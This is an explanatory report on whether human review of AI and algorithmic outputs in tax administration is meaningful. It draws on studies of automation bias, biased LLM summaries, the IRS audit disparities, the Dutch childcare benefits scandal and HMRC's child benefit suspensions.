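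*'Just like I thought'* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They were selective, trusting and following its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. The paper concludes that officers can use their discretion to correct a faulty recommendation, but that a fair AI can't be relied on to correct an officer's bias.

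A tax officer who believes that cash businesses hide income might readily accept a flag on a takeaway but question an equally good flag on a dentist. The override rate would then partly reflect the officer's opinions of the two trades. The police officers also had their own intuition to compare with the machine's advice, but a tax officer opening a software company's R&D claim for the first time may have no view about whether two databases can stay consistent. The officer may then get an intuition from the summary and later use it to judge the draft letter.

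### Telling good advice from bad

An officer's review is valuable if the officer rejects bad outputs more often than good ones. To test this in a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

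The participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases and overrode the fair AI as often as the discriminatory one, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues.

The 55% agreement rate is hard to interpret by itself because it doesn't show how often the participants would have made the same choice unaided. For the same reason, the centre's two descriptions of the experiment could both be accurate, though their emphases differ. EU Policy Lab (2024), the centre's policy design group, reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". A year later, EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one, and warned that oversight might even perpetuate discrimination.

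Participants' decisions were less biased by gender when they used the fair AI, although their own biases still showed. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. A tax officer's legal duty to reach the right figure should help, but the officer also works for a department that reports how much extra tax its checks bring in, and so could sincerely treat protecting revenue as the cautious choice.

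The professionals may also have had little chance of spotting the discrimination. One recommendation to hire a man over a similarly qualified woman looks unremarkable, and the pattern is visible only across many recommendations. The officers in the Groups A and B example were in the same position. This part of the result probably applies fairly well to tax, because even with training and legal duties, an officer can't see cases that went to other officers or to nobody.

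In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which the researchers had made wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the figure fell to about 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones.

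Some of that drop could be due to harder scans, because the right and wrong suggestions came with different images. The most experienced group was also small. Still, the drop is far too large to dismiss, and the radiologists were looking at all of the evidence when they made the mistake. Tax officers usually have more time and can ask for another bank statement. But an officer with a machine summary can finish a case without opening the report, whereas a radiologist can hardly avoid looking at the scan.

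Experienced people can also give AI advice too little weight. Auditors are perhaps the profession closest to tax officers, since both challenge figures in a business's accounts. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate of a complex accounting figure. The auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a computer's advice more than identical advice from a person.

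An officer with the same aversion might let a real underpayment go because a tool had found it. Auditors, however, have a reason to prefer a small adjustment because the client pays their firm, and the AI's involvement may only have given them an excuse. A taxpayer has no such influence over HMRC, but does have accountants who can challenge a computer's figure more comfortably than a specialist's. The experiment concerned a figure, and the research on tax inspectors in Senegal concerned the choice of whom to audit, so neither can show how an officer reads a machine summary or edits a suggested response.

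### How a summary changes with the person it describes

A score has an identifiable recommendation that a person can accept or reject, but a summary's choice of facts and wording may make one conclusion seem more natural than another even without a recommendation.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, measured this using social workers' descriptions of 617 older people's care needs from a London local authority. He used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to make a second version of each description with the person's gender changed. For example, "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", with the same age, flat and poor mobility. He removed records that wouldn't make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length.

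Four language models then summarised both versions of each record at six maximum lengths, producing 48 summaries per record and 29,616 in all. Rickman assessed them for counterfactual fairness, a standard under which a model treats someone fairly if changing only their gender or another protected characteristic would not change its output. Because the two versions of a record contained the same information, any systematic difference between their summaries had to come from the model.

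Rickman looked at each summary's tone, how often it used words about topics such as physical health, and its choice of individual words. He also checked the measuring tools, and dropped one program for scoring tone because it gave different scores to male and female versions of the original records. Using a biased measure could have made a fair summariser look biased.

The results depended heavily on the model. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences on any measure. Google's Gemma wrote more negative summaries of men than of women, with more about physical and mental health and more direct descriptions of their conditions. In one pair, it described the man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations. Either summary might pass a quick check against the record. A reader would have to see both to notice the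 difference, and a social worker would normally see only one.

An officer checking a machine summary faces the same difficulty, because they can look for false statements but the summary may contain only true ones. A tax authority could adapt Rickman's method by changing one irrelevant detail in a file, such as the owner's name or the quality of the English, and comparing the summaries of the two versions. HMRC tested its own summariser on finished R&D cases, so it may already have suitable material.

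Gemma and Llama 3 date from 2024, and Rickman used small versions with seven and eight billion parameters, so the results don't show that Copilot in 2026 has Gemma's biases. The records were also no longer than 500 words, much shorter than many R&D reports, so the models had less room to omit things than a summariser would have in an enquiry. The comparison between models may also be skewed, because Llama 3 had rewritten all the records before summarising them and might have handled text in its own style unusually well. The variation between models is the finding most likely to carry over, and it means that a good result for one summariser is little evidence about another.

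Rickman measured differences in the summaries, but no social worker in the study used one to make a decision. He argues that if services depend on need, understating women's needs could lead to women receiving less care. The concern is reasonable, but the size of the effect depends on what social workers do after reading the summaries.

Suppose a summariser omits the decisive passage from 50 out of 1,000 R&D reports. Officers read the full report in 30 of those 50 cases and find the passage. In 15 of the remaining 20, the passage would have changed the officer's mind, so the omissions cause 15 wrong decisions. That number might have been close to zero if officers had read every report in full, and nearly 40 if they had read none. The summariser is equally faulty in all three situations, so a test of the summaries alone can't distinguish between them.

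The earlier experiment with AI summaries and user reviews did measure readers' judgements, and the summaries changed their product ratings. An officer has a stronger reason than a shopper to read beyond a summary, because HMRC may have to defend the decision and the taxpayer will probably raise an important passage again if the officer ignores it. But a shopper can check a summary more easily, since reading all the reviews takes only a few minutes.

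Summaries may also have benefits that a test of their faults will miss. Rickman notes that electronic care records often span decades, so practitioners can't practically review everything, and that people have come to avoidable harm because workers didn't know about important details in their records. He also cites evidence that language models can summarise healthcare records better than people do. For a long tax file, it may therefore be more relevant to compare the summary with a tired officer's skim than with a careful reading. A summary could direct that officer to a detail they would otherwise miss.

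### Sending a drafted reply

In several health systems, a language model can now draft an answer to a patient's message before the doctor opens it. Much like a tax officer given a suggested response, the doctor must then compare the draft with the record, correct it and take responsibility for sending it.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked twenty practising primary care doctors to work through patients' messages in a simulation. The doctors were given AI-drafted replies, and the researchers had planted errors in four of them. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Depending on the draft, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty reply unchanged.

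With a sample of only 20 doctors, the estimates are imprecise. If eight of them send a faulty draft unedited, the rate among doctors in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. All the doctors had drafts, so the results can't show how many mistakes they would have made when writing for themselves. The experiment still establishes that qualified people, reviewing text in their own field and about to put their names to it, can let a serious error through most of the time.

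If about two-thirds of the reviews missed the error but only around 40% of the drafts were sent unedited, then some doctors edited a draft and left the error in. A tax authority that counted every edited draft as checked would include these drafts, even though the reviewer had missed the error.

Studies of real use seem more reassuring at first. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. Drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the drafts had reduced their workload.

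The difference from the simulation may arise partly because clinicians in a pilot can ignore a bad draft and write a short reply themselves, so the drafts they use are probably better than average. Many of the edits may also have been cosmetic. The review reports that researchers often measured editing by message length or the amount of changed text, and neither measure distinguishes a friendlier greeting from a corrected dose.

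The drafts may also be a source of the problem, and some researchers have concentrated on them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors in a large rural health system. The team built a tool that compares AI-written replies with real ones, and tried it on models including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The doctors' own replies are a far better reference point than edited drafts would be. The comparison measures the quality of the drafts, but it can't show whether a doctor would have noticed a bad one.

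How much of this applies to an enquiry depends on the letter. A doctor answering dozens of messages between appointments has good reason to hurry, but a tax officer writing a closure notice should have more time. Opening letters and routine requests for documents are more like the doctor's messages, because there are many of them and most follow a pattern, so an officer could easily get used to finding nothing wrong in the drafts.

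The taxpayer's ability to reply also makes a difference. A patient often can't tell that medical advice is out of date, while the engineers in the R&D case would know at once that HMRC had misdescribed their project. Taxpayers can therefore catch a false statement about their own affairs relatively easily, if they have the time and money to object. A wrong statement about tax law is harder to recognise, as the outdated medical advice was, especially for a sole trader without an accountant.

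### Ways to make people check

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of getting people to think before they agree with an AI. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a substitute for an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested substitutes, some of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it, which the researchers called cognitive forcing.

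Participants who faced an obstacle followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than those who only received an explanation, but they still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The obstacles helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, so a tax authority that used them might help its most careful officers more than the ones it is worried about.

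Forming a view on a fourteen-page report takes much longer than the few seconds needed to swap an ingredient, and an authority that adopted a summariser to save time might be reluctant to let officers spend that long. The officer would also have to make the provisional decision from the original documents, since a machine summary could influence it.

Explanations have had more mixed results. The experiment with Dutch police officers found that explaining a recommendation had no effect on their trust in it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. They found that explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. Explanations did little when they made the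 answer no easier to check.

The reasoning seems to apply to tax files too, although a tax file, unlike a maze, may not have one right answer. If a tool's explanation is that a claim resembles others that officers reduced, the officer has nothing in the file to check. If the explanation is that an invoice is dated two months after the accounting period ended, the officer can find the invoice in a minute. Even this kind of check does not reveal omissions, because a summary can give an accurate page number for every fact it includes without indicating what it leaves out.

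Warnings about automation bias are easy to give, and the law already relies on them to some extent. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the EU's decision to mention automation bias explicitly in its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the Act, the people overseeing such systems are meant to remain aware of the tendency. But awareness may reduce only one kind of error. When Skitka, Mosier and colleagues trained people about automation bias in a simulated cockpit in 2000, the participants made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors. On that evidence, HMRC's compulsory training for Copilot users might make an officer more suspicious of a drafted refusal but no more likely to find what a summary left out.

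The same cockpit study tested whether two people would do better than one. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation didn't report and to follow its wrong directions. The participants in each pair were looking at the same automated display, and a manager who approves a letter after reading the same summary as the caseworker is in a similar position. A second tax officer could still be useful, particularly one who starts from the company's report and hasn't seen the summary.

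Accountability has worked better. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. This was another flight simulation, but the result is especially relevant to tax because officers already have to justify their decisions to managers, reviewers and sometimes a tribunal. They are probably more careful than anonymous participants who will never hear about their decisions again.

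The type of accountability matters, since the improvement came when people had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. An officer whose manager mostly asks how many enquiries they have closed has a different incentive. Taxpayers also put some pressure on officers to be accurate, but unevenly. HMRC's figures for 2025–26 suggest roughly two statutory reviews for every hundred compliance checks, though the two counts don't cover exactly the same decisions. An officer may work for a long time before a taxpayer forces anyone to look again at something the software missed.

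## What happened in systems already in use

Public bodies have used some of these tools for years, and researchers have measured the effects of a few. Most of these studies concern case selection, where an authority's own records show who was audited and what the audit found. Comparable studies of machine summaries or machine-drafted letters in live tax enquiries do not seem to exist yet.

### Inspectors and an algorithm in Senegal

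Tax inspectors in Senegal have traditionally chosen which firms to audit at their own discretion. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which inspectors selected half of the annual audit programme and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half. The study's data include tax returns, customs records, Treasury payment records and third-party reports of firms' sales (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*).

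The inspectors selected audits better than the algorithm did. Officials were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit if the algorithm had selected it. The audits it selected also detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. Using the algorithm did not reduce corruption, although one reason for taking selection away from inspectors is the fear that they will spare firms that bribe them. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have increased detected evasion only moderately. They think the results reflect the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

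The 47% figure needs some caution because the estimates have changed a lot between versions of the study. An earlier abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* put the difference in evasion at 89%. Before that, *How to target enforcement at scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021) had found similar rates of evasion in the two groups. Fines were higher in the inspectors' cases because inspectors chose larger firms. The gap in how many audits took place has been steadier, at 17 or 18 points in the two most recent versions.

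That gap shows people limiting an algorithm's influence after it has made its selection. Brockmeyer writes in an abstract that the observable characteristics of the cases can't explain it. Inspectors may have exercised good judgement, knowing something about those firms that the data didn't contain, for example that a firm had stopped trading. They may also have just preferred the cases they had picked themselves, in which case the algorithm was never fairly tested.

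Skipped audits can make an algorithm look worse at finding evasion than it is. Suppose officials carry out 70 of 100 audits that inspectors selected and 53 of 100 that the algorithm selected, and every audit uncovers the same amount of evasion. The algorithm's list then yields 24% less evasion even though its cases were just as good. A tax authority comparing two selection methods therefore has to record which audits officials skipped and why.

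Human expertise doesn't always outperform an algorithm, even within Senegal. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), a separate study with the country's finance ministry, attributes gaps in performance to officials' limited knowledge and describes algorithms as a promising way to expand the tax base. An algorithm's value therefore depends partly on what officials already know.

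HMRC has much more data than Senegal's tax administration, so its models might well choose cases better than its officers do. The experiment's design would be more useful to HMRC than its result. A tax authority that lets people and software each fill half of an audit programme can directly compare the software's choices with what it would have done without the software.

### Racial disparities in United States audits

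The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the United States federal tax authority, doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to choose audits. But Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Their paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year and roughly 780,000 audits.

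They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. The method starts with the share of Black people in the population and adjusts it for how common each characteristic is among Black and non-Black people. As an invented example, suppose 12% of taxpayers are Black, so the starting odds are 12 to 88. Suppose also that Black people are three times as likely as non-Black people to have a particular taxpayer's first name, twice as likely to have the surname, and four times as likely to live in the neighbourhood. Multiplying the odds by 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 gives about 3.3 to 1, or a probability of 77%.

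This calculation assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The researchers therefore checked the probabilities against the self-reported race of about 2.5 million taxpayers in North Carolina's voter records and found them reasonably accurate. The main result also held when they used neighbourhood alone, and in four other tax years.

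They then estimated the gap in two ways. The first divides each taxpayer between the groups, so the taxpayer in the example counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one:

estimated audit rate for Black taxpayers = (sum of the probabilities for audited taxpayers) / (sum of the probabilities for all taxpayers)

This method gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. It probably understates the gap, because in the North Carolina data Black taxpayers were audited more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. Splitting each taxpayer between the two groups according to that probability hides this difference.

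The second method fits a straight line to the rise in audit rate with the probability of being Black. It gave a gap of 1.34 points, which is probably too high because names and neighbourhoods also reflect other factors that can affect audits, such as income. The true gap should therefore lie between 0.81 and 1.34 points, which is large given that the IRS audited only about 0.5% of all returns.

Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment through the tax system for workers on low and middle incomes. Black taxpayers claim it more often, and the IRS audits its claimants more than most people. Together, these explained only about a fifth of the gap. About 70–73% came from the IRS auditing Black claimants more often than other claimants. Other ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%, so the exact percentage is less reliable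 than the finding that this was an important cause.

A program called the Dependent Database automatically selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns, and no examiner reviewed its choices. It uses rules and risk scores to check things like whether a claimant's children live with them. This is a real case of the selection effect in the invented example with Groups A and B.

### Why the model chose as it did

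To explain the gap, the researchers also used almost 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. With these, they simulated different ways of choosing EITC returns and calculated who would have been audited under each. All the methods below audit about 1.45% of EITC claimants, the same share as the IRS audited.

| How the returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
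|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayments of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underpayments of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS couldn't use the methods based on true errors, since nobody knows the true errors before an audit, but these methods show what a perfectly accurate model would do. Such a model would select Black claimants more often than others if it were designed to find overclaimed credits, but less often if it were designed to find the most unpaid tax from any source.

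The two objectives select different people because they target different mistakes. Black claimants more often claimed a child who didn't meet the rules, which can disqualify them from a large credit. The biggest underpayments mostly came from people who hid so much business income that they seemed poor enough to qualify for the EITC, and these people were disproportionately non-Black. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that prioritising overclaimed credits contributed substantially to the gap.

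So human judgement shaped these audits, but largely before any taxpayer filed a return. Whoever decided what the model should detect probably had more influence over the racial gap than any examiner did.

The objective explains only part of the gap between Black and other claimants, which was 1.96 points in the actual audits and 1.08 points for the perfectly accurate search for overclaims. Prediction errors may account for some of the difference. For example, birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack information about the father, which could make a valid claim look doubtful.

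Cost may help explain why an authority would keep the existing approach. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Switching the objective would have increased the share of audits that were of returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. The researchers estimated that the extra underpayments detected would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would need more trained examiners or have to do fewer audits.

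The difference in audit rates comes from real audit records, although race is estimated. The evidence for the explanation is less direct, because it relies on simulations and the IRS keeps the details of its models confidential. The explanation is still fairly convincing, because the simulated search for predicted overclaims produced a gap of 1.75 points, close to the actual 1.96, and the Dependent Database's published purpose was to find people who didn't qualify for credits.

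### What the IRS changed

In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, the IRS (2023) accepted the study's general findings, which its own work had confirmed. It promised to substantially reduce postal audits aimed at the EITC and similar credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and said it was testing two other ways to select cases.

The IRS division responsible for Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) returns cut its examinations of them by 53% in the 2024 fiscal year, from 183,607 to 86,521, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. The division shifted staff to other work, and its other examinations rose from 64,526 to 160,107.

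Doing fewer audits doesn't necessarily make selection fairer. If the IRS had cut its 2014 audits of EITC claimants by 53% without changing how it selected them, the audit rate would have fallen from 3.00% to 1.41% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.49% for others. The gap would have shrunk from 1.96 percentage points to 0.92, but Black claimants would still have been almost three times as likely to be audited. The cut would still have helped the people who were spared an audit.

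The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing information about parents. One of its two trials would use machine learning to replace the existing rules, and the other would look for false business expenses. When TIGTA reported in May 2025, neither trial had produced results, and the IRS had set no goal for how far the racial gap should fall. The IRS said it would use the gap found in earlier research as a baseline and estimate the race of audited taxpayers once most audits had closed.

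Another problem was how the IRS judged its selections. It aimed for a low "no-change rate", the share of audits that produce no extra revenue. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the IRS counted an audit as a change when the taxpayer didn't reply or sent too little evidence. Suppose that out of 100 audits, 35 find an error, 25 confirm that the return was right and 40 end because the taxpayer didn't reply. The no-change rate is 25%, but it is about 42% among the 60 audits in which the IRS examined evidence.

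A taxpayer may not reply to an audit letter because they can't justify the claim, but they may also have moved, misunderstood the letter or been unable to get the documents. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely than others to reply. Because the IRS used past results to plan new audits, it risked targeting people who don't answer letters as if it had shown that they owed tax. When a taxpayer doesn't reply, a final decision against them can make the original selection look correct even though nobody tested it.

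GAO also found that some of the Dependent Database's risk scores varied by sex and hadn't been updated since 2001. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to calculate the no-change rate without the unanswered audits. This work will require analysts, and staff cuts may have made it harder. The Washington Times (2026) reports GAO's later finding that the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 AI-focused employees in early 2025.

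### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence that staff can correct a faulty score comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether each report needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used records about the people involved to predict whether a child would enter care or be the subject of another report, and scored each report from 1 to 20.

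A technical fault then caused the tool to show some wrong scores, often because a failed database query made it treat part of someone's history as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the correct scores and compared the workers' decisions with both versions. The fault provided a rare opportunity because deliberately showing wrong scores in real abuse cases would have been unethical.

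The tool influenced decisions. Among cases that a correct calculation would put in the highest risk category, workers sent 58% for investigation before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. The overall share investigated stayed at about 45%, so the tool seems to have changed which families they investigated more than how many. The study compared decisions over time and was not a randomised trial, but the researchers found no change in policy or in the type of calls that would explain such a sudden rise.

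Workers still didn't follow the scores blindly, and were more likely to override the tool when it was wrong. When it labelled a case a "mandatory" investigation, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. Workers investigated 66% of the cases with that label but only 57% of those the tool had labelled by mistake.

The workers were particularly good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators who then visited the families also opened a case more often when the score had been too low. This is reassuring because it means the workers were responding to more than the tool's score.

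De-Arteaga and colleagues think an important reason was that workers had other information. They had heard the call and could look up the family's correct history in the county's records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they had experience reading those records themselves. The tool gave a score with no explanation. An explanation might have helped them notice the fault, but it might also have discouraged them from checking the original data.

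This is good evidence against the idea that automation bias makes human review useless, but it has limits. Most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. A "correct" score was only the one the model should have produced, which isn't necessarily the right answer about a child. Workers also may not have realised that any score was wrong, since someone who relied only on the call and the family's records would have corrected many of the errors anyway.

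Whether a tax officer could do the same depends on where the officer's information comes from. An officer who receives a risk flag and then reads the taxpayer's bank records is in a similar position to the hotline workers, but one who reads only a machine summary has nothing else to check it against. In the invented R&D case, the officer never opened page eleven, which was the equivalent of the hotline workers' phone call.

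Tax officers also have less chance than the hotline workers to correct certain mistakes. The hotline workers saw low-scoring calls as well as high-scoring ones, so they could catch cases that the tool had underestimated, which was the mistake they were best at correcting. A tax officer usually sees only selected returns, so the returns that a tool had wrongly scored too low to select would never reach the officer.

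Scores that are too high are more worrying for an innocent taxpayer, and the hotline results are weaker on this kind of error. Workers showed no clear pattern of correcting overestimates except at the very top of the scale, and they still investigated more than half of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway. But a tax authority can't assume that its officers will catch most false flags just because they can see the original records.

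Over time, HMRC could also lose the advantage of experience. Many of its current officers learned to read a file without a summary or a live risk score, but future recruits may never have to. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same question about hotline workers who started after the tool was introduced, but they can't answer it with their data.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Failures like the Dutch scandal are far more visible than sound reviews. People who lose money complain, and journalists and parliaments investigate, but an officer's decision to reject a bad flag goes unreported. The scandal and HMRC's child benefit suspensions therefore show what can go wrong but not how often.

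The Dutch tax administration also pays childcare benefit. Its benefits office used a risk classification model that learned from earlier applications and gave new ones a score. Staff manually checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation found that these staff received no information about why an application had scored highly.

Staff who see a score without reasons have to look for a problem without knowing what it might be. They can't tell whether the score came from a missing invoice, an unusual number of childcare hours or something unrelated to entitlement, and the parent can't answer the suspicion either. But the hotline workers in Allegheny County also had a score without reasons, and they often corrected it. The missing explanation therefore can't be the only reason the Dutch checks failed to protect people.

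The rules on repayment made mistakes much more damaging. For years the benefits office applied an "all or nothing" approach, under which a small irregularity could cost a family the whole benefit. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove that they had paid €200 of their own share of the costs might have to repay all of it. Many families fell into serious debt, and even a careful official applying this rule could do little for them.

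The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that the benefits office had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a factor in the risk model. The authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. The office had also kept information about people's second nationalities that it no longer needed. The authority imposed a €2.75 million fine in December 2021.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice" and found that it violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration, and the government resigned a month later. A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in 2024, examined fraud policy more widely and again found that all three branches of the state had failed to protect people.

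The evidence doesn't support the common description of the scandal as the work of an algorithm. In some of the worst cases, officials investigating a childminding agency themselves decided to treat the parents who used it as suspects, judging them as a group. The inquiries established that the model used nationality and that the authorities treated families unlawfully. They don't appear to have measured how many families would have escaped a check without the model, or how many officials would have decided differently if they had known the reasons for a score.

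The regulator could find the nationality factor by inspecting the model's inputs, but that inspection alone would have missed the American disparity because the system there didn't use race.

### HMRC's child benefit suspensions

HMRC also had a failure in 2025, in a much simpler system. Child benefit is a regular payment to people raising children, and a claimant who leaves the UK for more than eight weeks normally loses it. HMRC compared its child benefit records with Home Office travel data to find families who seemed to have left and not returned. The government expected these checks to save about £350 million over five years.

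The travel data was incomplete, so a family back from a week's holiday could look the same as one that had emigrated. Some families from Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin. A UK system might not record their return because people cross the Irish border without routine passport checks. Other families had booked a flight and never taken it.

During its pilot, HMRC had also checked payroll records for signs that a parent was still working in the UK. It dropped this check to speed up the process when it expanded the scheme. It then suspended payments to about 23,500 families and asked them for evidence that they still lived in the country. Parents who had never moved abroad had to find documents to prove it while they went without the money.

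HMRC's later checks found that most of these families were still eligible. The rest may include families who had not emigrated but did not reply. HMRC would repeat the IRS's mistake if it treated an unanswered letter as proof that a suspension was right.

A match can be accurate for nearly everyone and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a million families go on holiday and return, and the system misses the return of 1% of them, or 10,000. Another 5,000 families emigrate. The match then flags 15,000 families as having emigrated, and two-thirds of them are still in the UK.

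Now suppose that payroll records show recent UK work for 8,000 of the 10,000 families flagged by mistake, and for none of those who emigrated. Checking those records first would leave 7,000 flagged families, of whom 2,000 would still be in the UK. This would reduce the share flagged by mistake from about 67% to about 29%. The remaining mistakes would mainly affect families without a parent on a payroll, such as those of carers and some self-employed people.

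HMRC apologised, brought back the payroll check and said it would give families a month to respond before stopping their payments. Parents know whether they came home, so the month lets HMRC ask them before a mistake costs them money.

This case is relevant to HMRC's promise that trained caseworkers always make the final decision when AI supports it, although the case wasn't a tax enquiry and didn't need a predictive model or a language model to go wrong. Because a suspension is temporary, HMRC could keep such a promise and still stop a family's money before anyone made a final decision. Having an officer decide each suspension wouldn't have helped much if the officer saw only the travel record. The payroll check would have given the officer a reason to doubt that record.

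## What a meaningful review requires in practice

In the child benefit case, HMRC could use payroll records to test what the travel data suggested. An officer reviewing software output in a tax enquiry likewise needs information that the software didn't produce, along with the skill, time and freedom to act on it. UK data protection law requires some of this for human involvement to count as meaningful, but largely leaves the practical details to the tax authority.

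### What the officer needs

Officers need the source documents, because otherwise they can only compare one software output with another, as the officer in the invented R&D case did. Reading every page of every file may not be realistic, but some statements take much more reading to check than others. If a summary gives a page number for an £8,000 payment to a subcontractor, the officer can look at that page. Confirming that the company described no technological uncertainty requires reading the whole document, so an officer should never tell a taxpayer that something is missing from a document without reading all of it.

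The officer also needs to know why the claim was flagged. The officer can check a reason such as "Staff costs continue after the project's end date" by reading a page or two. But "This claim resembles others that officers reduced" gives the officer nothing to look up and no way to tell when the concern has been resolved, so the enquiry may continue until the officer finds something wrong. As Nathwani points out, with a black-box model the officer can only guess at the reason. It is then more honest for the officer to record that the flag came without a reason, and what they decided to test.

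General warnings about automation bias did not reduce omission errors in the cockpit experiment, so officers also need a list of the tool's known errors. An officer who has been warned that a summariser tends to drop technical passages from reports longer than ten pages at least knows which part of the file to check. Without a specific warning, the officer may spend the review correcting minor errors, such as wrong dates.

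An officer has to understand page eleven as well as read it. An officer who can't judge how hard the engineers' problem was may well rely on whichever account is easiest to follow, which will often be the software's. A specialist can help, but should read the company's report before reading the draft letter.

Managers can easily promise officers enough time and then take it away. Suppose a report takes 40 minutes to read and its summary takes five. An authority that allows ten minutes per report has in effect decided that officers won't read most of them, even if its guidance requires them to.

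An officer needs the authority to change the result of the AI output as well as its wording, for example by turning a refusal into an acceptance. Officers must also be able to use this authority without being put at a disadvantage, whether by a reprimand or by extra work. If accepting a draft takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification and a manager's approval, a busy officer has a reason to accept it whenever the case is doubtful. Green lists written justifications and managers' approval among the mechanisms that researchers should evaluate, and they may well prevent some careless overrides. It would be fairer to require the same justification for either choice.

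Officers also need somewhere to report faults they find in a tool. Members of HMRC's Professional Standards Committee, which advises on how HMRC uses its powers, wanted "defined routes for errors to be escalated, acknowledged, and corrected", according to minutes quoted in Tax Adviser's *AI in tax administration* (2025).

Green doubts that conditions like these are enough. He found that under policies calling for "meaningful" oversight, people should be able to override the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information. He argues that people in high-stakes settings can usually override algorithms already but tend to do it badly, that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people find it very hard to avoid relying on a tool. An authority should therefore treat these conditions as a minimum and check whether its reviews work.

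### A review record for the R&D case

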